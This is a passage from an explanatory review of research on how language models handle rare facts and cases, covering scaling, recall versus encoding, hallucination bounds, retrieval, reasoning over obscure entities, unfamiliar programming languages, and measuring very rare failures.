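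Accuracy on rare facts improved slowly with model size. On questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. By extending that line, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, although their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. Reaching the higher figure means extending the trend nearly seven powers of ten beyond the largest model tested. Human accuracy is also a demanding target here, because the annotators had the background text in front of them.

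*When Not to Trust Language Models* gave less reason to expect larger models to recall rare facts better. On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and a version of the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Increasing size mainly improved accuracy on questions about popular subjects.

### Model size and topic frequency

Those models are now several generations old. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 newer ones and combined size and rarity in a single formula. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked the resulting 8,913 references against bibliographic databases. A reference's score depended on the accuracy of its details, such as title, authors and year, multiplied by its relevance to the topic. The average score lies between 0 and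 1 and approximately follows

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ).

P is the number of parameters, in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications, and roughly measures how much training text covers the topic. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fitted constants are α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19.

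The table gives the formula's predictions for the rarest and the most common topic.

| Parameters | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.81 |

Smith and colleagues fitted the constants to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The formula explains 60% of the variance in those models' scores. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training, since the scores of models of equal size differed by up to 0.23. According to the fitted constants, making a model ten times larger raises the score as much as having 1,600 times as many works on the topic.

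DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic, though the published constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far below Kandpal and colleagues' estimates, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

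Comparing only these two topics exaggerates how much rarity matters for this model. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had almost no correlation with topic frequency (0.02), which Smith and colleagues attribute to its high scores on nearly every topic. The request was also harder for the rural topic, which had only 32 works from which to choose ten, compared with 1.2 million for climate change.

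A second result avoids part of this problem because it is limited to references that models got right. The median correct reference from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Larger models therefore do recall more obscure papers. The smallest models sometimes repeat a template. For example, eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book with different years.

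### Facts that models hold but fail to recall

A model can score low on references because it lacks the facts or because it can't recall them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a test built to separate these causes. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and the paper's running example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

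To test encoding, the researchers give the model the article's text up to just before the answer. In one task the model completes the sentence, and in the other it answers a question about the fact, given the same text. They collect eight responses for each task. A fact counts as encoded if more than half of the responses to at least one task are correct.

The recall test leaves out the article and uses four differently worded questions, two that ask for the club and two that ask for the band. The model must answer each question correctly in more than half of its responses. The researchers ran the questions with and without "thinking", where the model generates intermediate text before it answers.

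The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking, but only 11% or 12% with it. In models trained to use thinking, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts that they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded.

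Most of the difference between rare and popular facts appeared in recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Among encoded facts, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Thinking cut that gap to 12.5 points.

The definitions account for some of this contrast. A model has to pass only one of two tasks to show encoding but all four questions to show recall, so small differences on each question add up to a larger gap in recall. If success on each question were independent, pass rates of 96% for popular facts and 89% for rare ones would give recall rates of 85% and 63%, almost exactly the reported gap. The questions are surely not independent, so the real magnification is smaller, but the 21-point gap is still probably larger than the difference a user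 would see on a single question.

The choice of facts also favours high encoding. The researchers dropped any fact if a model with web search flagged its questions as ambiguous, which probably removed poorly documented subjects. They describe the remaining facts as relatively prominent and caution that results may differ for other material.

### Facts that thinking does not recover

Results were different for facts about Arab culture. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, collected 791,060 such facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They asked five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, about each fact in both Arabic and English, eight times per question. They classed a fact as known if at least three quarters of the answers were right, and as unknown if fewer than a quarter were. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were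 unknown.

Thinking before answering made little difference. It raised the share of facts that Google's Gemma-4-12B knew from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. Changing the thinking setting of the largest model, gpt-oss-120B, from low to high produced about twenty times as much intermediate text but raised the known share in Arabic only from 11.5% to 16.1%. Gemma generated about twice as much intermediate text for facts it did not know as for facts it did, and its answers on the unknown facts were nearly always wrong.

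Aijaz and colleagues argue that the models lack these facts, since for 91% to 98% of the unknown ones, all eight answers were wrong. This is not conclusive, because a model could answer a direct question wrongly eight times and still pass WikiProfile's encoding test for that fact, in which it sees the article text. Aijaz and colleagues did not run such a test, and they acknowledge that the facts might be stored but impossible to extract. They point out that this would make no difference to the user in practice.

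Model size explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. In the newer Gemma 4 family, Aijaz and colleagues found that the share of facts known in Arabic nearly doubled, to 12.9%, as size increased from 12 to 31 billion parameters. The sizes of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are not public, but both are probably much larger than any model in the Arabic study.

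The choice of facts seems to matter at least as much. Calderon and colleagues' figures imply that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 recalled at least 37% of WikiProfile's facts without thinking. The newer, 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 recalled only 17% of the Arab-culture facts when asked in English. The cut-offs differ, but WikiProfile also required success on four questions rather than one. Even among the tenth of Arab-culture facts with the most page views on Arabic Wikipedia, every model missed at least 58%.

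Grading errors make the Arabic results look somewhat worse than they are. Aijaz and colleagues graded answers by text matching, which disagreed with a more careful judge in 4.6% to 13.4% of cases, mostly because it rejected correct answers. These errors are large compared with the 6.5% of facts counted as known, but correcting them would still leave most of the unknown facts unknown.

The two sets of results are compatible if the smaller models never encoded most of the Arab-culture facts, because thinking also recovers few unencoded facts in WikiProfile. Someone could check this by running the encoding test on the Arab-culture facts, preferably with the largest models as well. Until then, the finding that recall is the main obstacle applies to the strongest models on fairly prominent facts, and there is no good reason to extend it to the whole tail.

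### Facts that appear once in training

There is also a theoretical reason to expect errors on rare facts, even from a model trained on perfect data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, a model's error rate satisfies

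err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. The term m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's outputs that have a probability above 1/m under the model and the share of training examples that do.

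The singleton rate estimates how often a model will be asked a question whose answer never appeared in the training data, as in the Good–Turing estimate described earlier. The model can only guess or decline. Pre-training rewards it for matching the training text, including how often that text gives an answer, so it guesses. δ tends to be small after pre-training for the same reason. If the two shares differed, the model could predict the text better by adjusting its probabilities.

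Suppose that 20% of the examples are each the only mention of somebody's birthday, and that δ is zero. With 100 million examples, the model errs on at least 18% of questions. With a million, the third term is much larger and the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%. The theorem would still hold if the model memorised every birthday it saw once and made its errors only on birthdays it never saw.

The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. If a village's name suggests its country, a model can do better than the bound. The proof also assumes that the training data contain no errors and that users ask the same mix of questions as appears in the data. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these two assumptions fail.

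A model can avoid the bound by declining to answer. Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), also linked the error rate to facts seen once, but it left out "I don't know" as a response. The 2025 paper allows it, and stresses that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pre-training. A system that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, with a large δ, but post-training can move a model towards this behaviour.

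According to Kalai and colleagues, the way developers test models discourages abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that declines when unsure. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

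By contrast, at least one tester, the research organisation Epoch AI, now tells models not to abstain. According to *SimpleQA Verified*, a page on Epoch's own runs of a Google test of short factual questions, it added this instruction in August 2026 and retired the scores it had measured without it. The change may measure recall more cleanly, but a developer could not use the scores to learn whether a model declines to answer at the right times.

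Models do not yet consistently decline to answer when they cannot recall a fact. In the Arab-culture study, Llama-3.1-8B expressed uncertainty on 51.5% of the facts it could not recall when asked in Arabic, but on only 5.0% when asked in English. A separate detector may do better. Aijaz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state just before it answers. The classifier distinguished known facts from those the model never got right with an AUC between 0.89 and 0.95, though they tested it only on these clear-cut cases.

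They also simulated a system that answers only if a trial answer matches the answer key, which a real service would not have. With Gemma-4-12B in Arabic, this cut confident wrong answers from 90.3% of queries to 1.6% and lowered accuracy only from 8.5% to 6.9%. The system also left 91.5% of the questions unanswered, so a service for people who ask about Arab culture would need some way to find the answers.

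### Looking facts up

A model may not need to memorise rare facts if it can look them up. In a retrieval system, a program called a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question. The system adds the few most relevant passages to the model's input, and the model uses them to answer.

The two main types of retriever are word-matching and dense. A word-matching retriever such as BM25 scores a passage by how often it contains the question's words, gives more weight to unusual words, and corrects for the passage's length. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers), then picks the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's, so it can find a relevant passage that uses different words from the question.

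Early results supported the objection. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a paragraph containing the answer, accuracy was higher on rare facts than on common ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a dense retriever beat GPT-3 without retrieval on questions about the least popular subjects. Retrieval sometimes made large models less accurate on popular subjects, because the retrieved passage misled them on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

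These benefits depend on finding the right passage, and dense retrievers also have difficulty with rare names. Asked about Pope John XIX, one returned a passage about John X of Antioch, apparently because it matched the common word "John" and missed the numeral. *RPDR* tries to correct this with extra training. Its method first generates questions about rare entities from a database. A second model then tries to reconstruct each question and answer from their vectors alone. The retriever is trained only on the examples that this model can reconstruct, on the theory that their vectors preserve the details of the name.

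The table shows results on PopQA. The retrieval columns give the share of questions whose correct answer appeared in the top ten passages. The last column gives the share of rare questions that GPT-3.5 then answered correctly.

| Retriever | Retrieval, rare entities | Retrieval, frequent entities | Answers, rare entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22.7% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 62.6% | 53.8% | 30.5% |
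| Contriever (dense) | 52.3% | 80.0% | 29.7% |
| RPDR (Contriever with extra training) | 74.5% | 81.3% | 41.4% |

Contriever was much worse on rare entities than on frequent ones, while BM25 was better. RPDR's extra training raised Contriever's retrieval on rare entities by 22 points and GPT-3.5's answer accuracy by nearly 12. Sending each question to whichever of RPDR and BM25 seemed more likely to succeed raised retrieval further, to 79.1%. On a second set of questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy on rare entities was 36.4% with RPDR and 35.9% with BM25, so the gain may not carry over to other data.

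Unusual spellings remained a problem. Of 50 failures reviewed, 72% involved names with complex forms or rare characters. The selection step probably makes this worse, since it discards names that the second model cannot reconstruct. The "rare" group contained only entities with a frequency between 10 and 100, so the results do not cover the most obscure ones.

Models can also miss the answer when search finds the right passage. With RPDR, the answer was in the top ten passages for 74.5% of rare questions, but GPT-3.5 gave it for only 41.4%. Strict marking explains some of the difference, and GPT-3.5 is an old model. *Think Before You Link* (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models. It tests whether models can match names in several languages to database entries using search. Models that reasoned about the results made one or two searches per name, while the others made three to five.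 The others found the right entry more often but were less accurate, because they did not make good use of what they found.

In that study, the dense retriever found the right entry on the first search 25% to 40% of the time, compared with 6% to 15% for BM25, whereas BM25 did better on PopQA's rare entities. BM25 matches words, so it probably does worse when the name and the entry are in different languages. A retriever that works well on rare English names may therefore be a poor choice for other parts of the long tail.

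Web search can lower scores. Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *LPFQA*, tested models on about 500 questions drawn from professional forums, in fields from law to aerospace. Adding a search tool lowered the scores of eight of the ten models, and the average fell from 39.2 to 35.0. *LPFQA* attributes the drop to the difficulty of finding such knowledge online and to search results that misled the models. But a tool for running code, which retrieves nothing, also lowered the average, to about 36, so much of the loss may come from how these models handled tools in general.

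Models with search do better on broader tests of factual questions. On *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a Google benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on questions that allow search and 76.4% on questions that do not. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 73.2% and 30.6%, respectively. Both models date from late 2025. The two sets contain different questions, so these differences do not measure the benefit of search, and the benchmark does not report rare facts separately. A developer who relies on search would need to test the complete system on rare questions, because testing the model alone would miss errors where the retriever confuses a rare name with a more common one.

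## Applying familiar rules to unfamiliar cases

A model that finds or recalls a rare fact still has to draw the right conclusion from it. *In Search of the Long-Tail* tested this step by filling in simple rules with common things, then with less common ones, and comparing how well models judged the resulting statements. The paper's claim about the long tail is based on this experiment, and "long tail" here means statements to which a model itself assigns low probability.

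### How LINK builds a rare statement

The test needed statements that were unlikely but true. The researchers generated them with a method they named LINK (Logic-Induced-Knowledge-Search), which starts from a rule whose variables each have a type. Their rule about food allergies is roughly:

allergic_to(Person X, Allergen A) & type_of(Ingredient Z, Allergen A) & ingredient_in(Ingredient Z, Dish B) → cannot_eat(Person X, Dish B)

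LINK leaves "Person X" as it is and fills in the other variables one at a time, first the allergen, then the ingredient, then the dish. Each variable goes through the same three steps:

1. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, proposes up to 200 values. If the ingredient is butter, for example, the prompt asks for dishes that contain butter.
2. A critic model, Google's Flan-T5-XXL, checks each value. It judges whether saag chicken is a dish and whether butter is an ingredient in it. LINK accepts a value if the critic's probability for "yes" exceeds a threshold, which starts at 0.85 and drops until something passes.
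3. Llama-7B, a small model from Meta, ranks the accepted values by the likelihood of the statements they produce. LINK keeps the least likely 75%, up to a maximum of 200.

Keeping the most likely values instead produces a matching set of head statements. Each finished statement includes only the parts of the rule that mention the person, such as "Person X is allergic to dairy, so Person X cannot eat saag chicken". The model under test has to supply the missing fact that the dish contains butter.

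The critic matters most in the tail. On a few sampled rules, removing it cut the share of correct statements from 91% to 33% in the tail and from 93% to 60% in the head.

The researchers tested a simpler method on 200 rules, asking GPT-4 and ChatGPT to fill in a whole rule at once and to use "less frequent terms". For each method, they subtracted the average log-likelihood of the intended tail statements from that of the head statements. The gap was 0.48 for LINK, −0.02 for GPT-4 and −0.14 for ChatGPT, so the two chat models' "less frequent" statements were no less likely than their ordinary ones. Ten different wordings of the instruction had similar effects.

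The paper attributes this to training, which teaches models to produce likely text and so makes it hard for them to produce unlikely text on request. Ranking GPT-4's finished statements and keeping the least likely ones barely helped, presumably because few were unlikely to begin with. LINK discards likely values at every step, so the effect accumulates. When the researchers replaced LINK's ranking with random sampling, they could no longer separate its head and tail statements.

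Even so, LINK's tail is fairly mild. InstructGPT generated every value in it, so it contains only things an older model could produce when prompted. For example, one of the paper's tail statements is that a person with hepatitis should take the drug sofosbuvir, and hepatitis is a well-known disease.

### The LINT results

The researchers used LINK with 417 rules about time, place, physical properties, and outcomes such as allergies and cures to build LINT, a dataset of about 108,000 statements, half from the head and half from the tail. After crowd workers checked a sample, 1,925 head statements and 1,856 tail statements remained for the test.

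Models had to judge whether each statement's conclusion followed from its premise. The researchers turned every statement into 13 questions, some of which negated the conclusion so that the right answer was "no". A model got credit for a statement only if it answered all 13 correctly.

GPT-4 got full credit on 23.64% of head statements and 18.66% of tail statements. The paper describes this as a 21% drop, which is relative to the head score and equals five percentage points. ChatGPT fell from 2.62% to 1.28%, or from about 50 statements to 24, and Llama 2 70B fell from about 11 statements to 5. Because these scores are so close to zero, the relative drops of about 50% are weak evidence about either model. Human accuracy was 83.1% on the head and 82.4% on the tail.

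The paper's appendix also gives GPT-4's average accuracy per question, which doesn't require it to get all 13 right. The table shows both scores, with head results before tail results.

| Domain | GPT-4, all 13 right | GPT-4, average per question | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 36.9% → 28.1% | 83.1% → 79.0% | 84.7% → 83.2% |
| Outcomes and effects | 41.2% → 33.4% | 81.8% → 80.2% | 83.8% → 85.1% |
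| Physical properties | 9.2% → 7.2% | 67.1% → 63.4% | 82.3% → 82.5% |
| Place | 2.9% → 3.4% | 68.9% → 67.1% | 75.7% → 67.4% |

Per question, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 1.6 to 4.2 points. As in WikiProfile's four-question recall test, the strict rule magnifies a small difference.

GPT-4's overall drop is probably real. If the statements were independent, a five-point difference would be nearly four times its standard error. But many statements share a rule, so the true uncertainty is larger. GPT-4's better tail score on questions about place means very little, since the percentages correspond to 2 statements out of 70 and 3 out of 89.

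The comparison with humans was uneven because people answered one question per statement and could use search engines, while the models had to answer 13 questions without searching. On the per-question score, GPT-4 was within two or three points of humans on head statements about time or outcomes. Most of the large overall gap therefore comes from the scoring, although a gap of at least 15 points remains for physical properties.

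Some of the labels are also doubtful. The answer key came from majority votes of three crowd workers, and a second group of workers agreed with it only about 83% of the time. When the first group rejected a conclusion, the researchers treated it as contradicting its premise, but a conclusion can fail to follow from a premise without contradicting it. Sofosbuvir treats only hepatitis C, so a model could reasonably say that a person with unspecified hepatitis need not take it. GPT-4 also lost credit when it said that the drinking age depends on the country and so refused to conclude that someone aged 17 years and 8 months cannot drink bourbon.

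Another tail statement is that a dhak (a large Indian drum) will not fit in a bag that has trouble holding a pandeiro (a Brazilian hand drum). GPT-4 replied that the size of one drum does not directly relate to the size of the other. As with the Tarapacá example, the wrong answer may have come from a missing fact (how big the drums are) or from weak inference (failing to compare their sizes).

All three models are from 2023, several generations ago, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. Later studies have tested the same ability in other ways.

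### Obscure names in familiar questions

To build *CoLoTa*, Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025) replaced famous names with obscure ones in questions and claims from two existing datasets. For example, a question about whether Barack Obama and François Mitterrand could have met while both were presidents became one about two little-known council members. The test has 3,300 such items, all answerable with facts in Wikidata. A person or thing counts as rare if Wikidata has few statements about it.

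Every model did worse on the obscure versions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83% to 64%. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 88% to 67%. The questions are true-or-false, so guessing would get about half of them right if the two answers are equally common. On that assumption, o1 knew the answer to about 76% of the original questions but only about 38% of the obscure ones it answered. It still answered 97% of the obscure questions.

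Rarity is only part of the reason for this drop. Toroghi and colleagues also reworded unclear questions and made some harder by adding a step, for example by naming a person born in a city instead of the city itself. The original datasets had been public since 2021, so models may have seen their questions in training.

*CoLoTa* goes further than LINT in separating facts from inference. The researchers read the models' written reasoning and gave it two scores. The factual score is the share of stated facts that Wikidata supports, and the reasoning score is the share of responses in which every step follows from the ones before it. On the questions, o1's factual score without worked examples fell from 0.95 to 0.69, and its reasoning score fell from 1.00 to 0.83. GPT-3.5's factual score fell from 0.63 to 0.54, but its reasoning score barely changed.

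Wrong facts therefore account for much of the difficulty, but o1 also made more logical errors when the subject was obscure. Factual and logical errors are hard to separate completely, because a model that lacks a fact may skip a step to reach an answer. Some errors are plainly logical, such as GPT-3.5's argument that if a man is an Orthodox Christian, the director of a film about his life is also unlikely to fast during Ramadan.

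A follow-up dataset, *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026), suggests that newer models still have trouble combining facts with everyday rules. It contains 15,000 questions, such as why a particular politician would not need a visa to attend a football match. The researchers report that recent reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, often answered wrongly and invented facts. To build the dataset, they had GPT-5.1 propose general rules, which people then checked, but they took the facts about particular people and places from Wikidata because models are prone to getting them wrong.

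If missing facts are the main problem, extra reasoning should help little unless the model can also look things up. *Think Before You Link* found that reasoning without search had no significant effect on rare entities in its name-matching test. Search improved the results of one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model by 3.8% overall and by 18.8% on entities with little Wikidata coverage.

### Rare tasks that need no rare facts

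Some tasks, such as sorting a list of words into reverse alphabetical order, test little besides the ability to apply a rule, because the question contains all the necessary information. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that probability would affect language models' performance even on these tasks. It argued that, because models are trained to predict the next word in internet text, they should do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely string of words. It predicted that unlikely input would also lower performance, but by less.

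The same group later tested whether training a model to reason removes this weakness. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview four tasks, including reversing a list of words and decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Accuracy on the cipher was 92% when the hidden message was a highly probable sentence and 47% when it was among the least probable, although the decoding rule was the same.

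McCoy and colleagues also compared five common tasks with variants that are rare in internet text. For example, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet is common online, but a 12-place shift is rare. Earlier models did much worse on some of the rare variants, but o1-preview did about equally well on both versions of every task.

Part of the reason was that the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference. When every word in the sorting task began with the letter "i", o1-preview did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. On the ciphers, the gap in performance between shifts of 13 and 12 places reappeared when the hidden message was less probable.

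The gap also appeared in the amount of computation. When forming acronyms, o1-preview was right 100% of the time using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second, but it generated far more intermediate text for the second. A user would wait longer and pay more for almost the same accuracy. In three of the five pairs of tasks, however, the model used almost the same amount of text for both.

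These results suggest that reasoning training narrowed the gap without closing it, at least in a model from September 2024. McCoy and colleagues proposed that a component that does not depend on probabilities, such as one that runs Python code, might overcome the problem.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

Two studies from 2026 test that suggestion. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) asked models to solve 80 short programming problems in five obscure languages. Public code in these languages is scarce. Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many GitHub repositories as each of them. One of the five, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and another, Whitespace, is written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks.

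The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with the full documentation in the prompt and up to five attempts with error messages. Three worked examples raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average. No model solved any problem in these languages above the easiest of the four levels.

This drop overstates the effect of rarity, because the languages' inventors made them hard to use. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge this, but they give no human scores for comparison. Scores also don't closely follow rarity across the languages. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has 86 repositories, and solved nothing in Whitespace, which has 125.

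In Whitespace and two other languages, most of GPT-5.4's programs broke the language's basic grammar and never ran. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, more of them ran but gave the wrong output, often because the model chose the right general method but made a mistake translating it into code.

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) followed up with the same problems in four of the five languages. The models now worked as agents that could edit files and run programs as often as they liked before submitting up to three answers. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems. In the earlier study, it averaged about 5% on the same four languages, with error messages but without these tools.

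Much of the improvement in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 came from not writing the unfamiliar languages directly. The strongest agents wrote Python programs that generated the required code, then tested and corrected those programs. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems two models solved under different conditions.

| Condition | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with up to five attempts | 5 | Not tested |
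| Agent that must write Brainfuck directly | 29 | 27 |
| Agent that may generate Brainfuck with Python | 79 | 64 |

GPT-5.4 did nearly as well with JavaScript and Rust as with Python, so the benefit came from having some familiar language to work in. In Python, the agent can name and reuse each part of a calculation, whereas in Brainfuck it has to track every memory position itself.

Weaker agents gained much less from the tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 25% across the four languages and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11%, although both scored above 70% on a popular benchmark of Python repairs. Written advice to use the Python method barely helped. When Sharma and colleagues instead supplied ready-made helper code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to solving 64, but Haiku went only from 4 to 7.

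By mid-2026, the strongest agent with the right tools did nearly as well on short programming tasks in unfamiliar languages as in familiar ones. The gap remained wide for weaker models, and for strong models that had to write the unfamiliar language directly. A developer may therefore greatly underestimate the finished product by testing a model without tools, or overestimate a cheaper version by testing only the strongest agent.

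These results apply most clearly where a system can check its own work. A model that runs its program in an interpreter can see immediately if the program fails, but it has no comparable way to find out that it has the wrong birthplace for a council member. Sharma and colleagues could not inspect the models' training data, so they do not claim that the languages were entirely new to the models.

### Combining things seen once

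Rare cases often combine several rare elements. A model's training data may mention an obscure ingredient once and an obscure allergy once, but never the two together. Feldman's theorem, described earlier, explains why memorising single examples can help a model when similar cases come up again. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that memorisation can also help with combinations that never appeared in training.

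Their proof concerns a simple linear model. Each training example contains a few features out of a very large number, and its label is

y = Σ βᵢxᵢ + noise,

where xᵢ is 1 or −1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is not, and βᵢ is the feature's unknown weight. Some features are common and many are rare. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit the training data as closely as possible, which without noise means fitting every example exactly.

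The argument relies on most examples containing at most one rare feature. Suppose the common features in an example have weights of 3 and 5, which the learner can work out from other examples. If the label is 10 and there is no noise, the one rare feature must have a weight of 2. The learner can find this weight from a single example and then add it to the weight of another rare feature, even if it has never seen the two together.

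When training labels are noisy, the learner cannot tell how much of a label comes from a rare feature and how much from chance. Combining t rare features, each seen once in training, then adds an expected squared error of roughly σ²t, where σ² is the noise variance. The error grows with each rare feature in the question but stays small if the training data are accurate.

The guarantees require feature frequency to fall quickly with rank. If the frequency of the feature at rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, the proof requires α to be above 1 without noise and above 2 with it. Zipf's law has an exponent of exactly 1, outside both ranges. In simulations with that exponent, errors were higher because too many examples contained several rare features at once.

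Zhou and colleagues also trained small neural networks to add up the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits. The researchers also included ten characters from other alphabets, gave each a value from 0 to 9, and showed each one only once in training. They then tested the networks on pairings of two of these characters, a combination the networks had never seen.

Networks that processed each image separately and then combined the results did well if they had memorised the training data. The simplest had a test loss of 0.18, which rose to 2.87 when the researchers used a strong penalty on large weights to discourage memorisation. A network that mixed the three images from the start had a loss of about 23 with or without the penalty, even though it also fitted the training data closely. Memorisation helped only the networks whose design let them reuse what they had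 learned about each image.

The penalty may have harmed the networks in ways unrelated to memorisation, so this comparison does not isolate the cause. The test also reused the exact character images from training, so it measured recombination of familiar images, not recognition of new ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that memorisation can also hurt when a rare example is mislabelled or a feature is only accidentally linked to the answer. They did not test language models, which process all the words of a question together and learn from text instead of labelled sums, so it is unclear how far the result applies to them.

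## Measuring failures too rare for ordinary tests

In the tests described so far, models failed often enough for a few hundred or a few thousand questions to show a difference. For a busy service, failures that happen once in 10,000 or 100,000 runs also matter. A model with 99.9% accuracy makes 1,000 errors per million queries, while one with 99.999% accuracy makes ten. Ordinary benchmarks can hardly distinguish the two. Even the 99.9% model would get a perfect score on a 300-question test 74% of the time.

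### How many runs a test needs

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs roughly 474,000 trials in total, with no other failures.

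Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, warns that seeing no side effects in a trial does not prove that a treatment has none. Likewise, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a test finds no failures, the standard exact confidence interval for the failure rate has a lower limit of zero, so the test can't distinguish a model that fails once in a million runs from one that never fails.

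Estimating a failure rate takes more trials than showing that it is low. The standard error of a failure rate p measured over n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for a rate of 1 in 100,000, a standard error of one in a million requires about ten million trials, which would produce about 100 failures. In general, a standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 failures, however rare the failures are.

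These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which is often untrue when a tester repeats the same prompts. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 prompts 300 times without a failure. If every prompt has the same small risk of failure, the 300,000 runs give a bound of 1 in 100,000. But if the model always fails on some prompts and never on others, the repeats add no information and the bound rises to 3 in 1,000. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* addresses the same problem in data on children who had each received several treatments. Because there were no adverse events, the data could not show how strongly one child's results were correlated, so the study calculated separate limits for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

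### Errors in the answer key

A test can't measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 if its answer key is wrong more often than that. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) examined fifteen popular benchmarks for such errors. The researchers gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer didn't match the key. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One removed question described cows in ten stalls and later referred to "the twenty stalls". The researchers call the cleaned sets "platinum benchmarks", because a perfect score on them should be possible.

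Removing 26 faulty questions and correcting another in a 300-question sample of GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, cut the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2. Faulty questions accounted for 77% of the errors on SVAMP, another set of simple maths problems, but only 5% on a set of high-school maths questions. Many of the remaining errors followed a pattern. For example, when asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. The models tested date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the faults in the benchmarks affect newer models' scores too.

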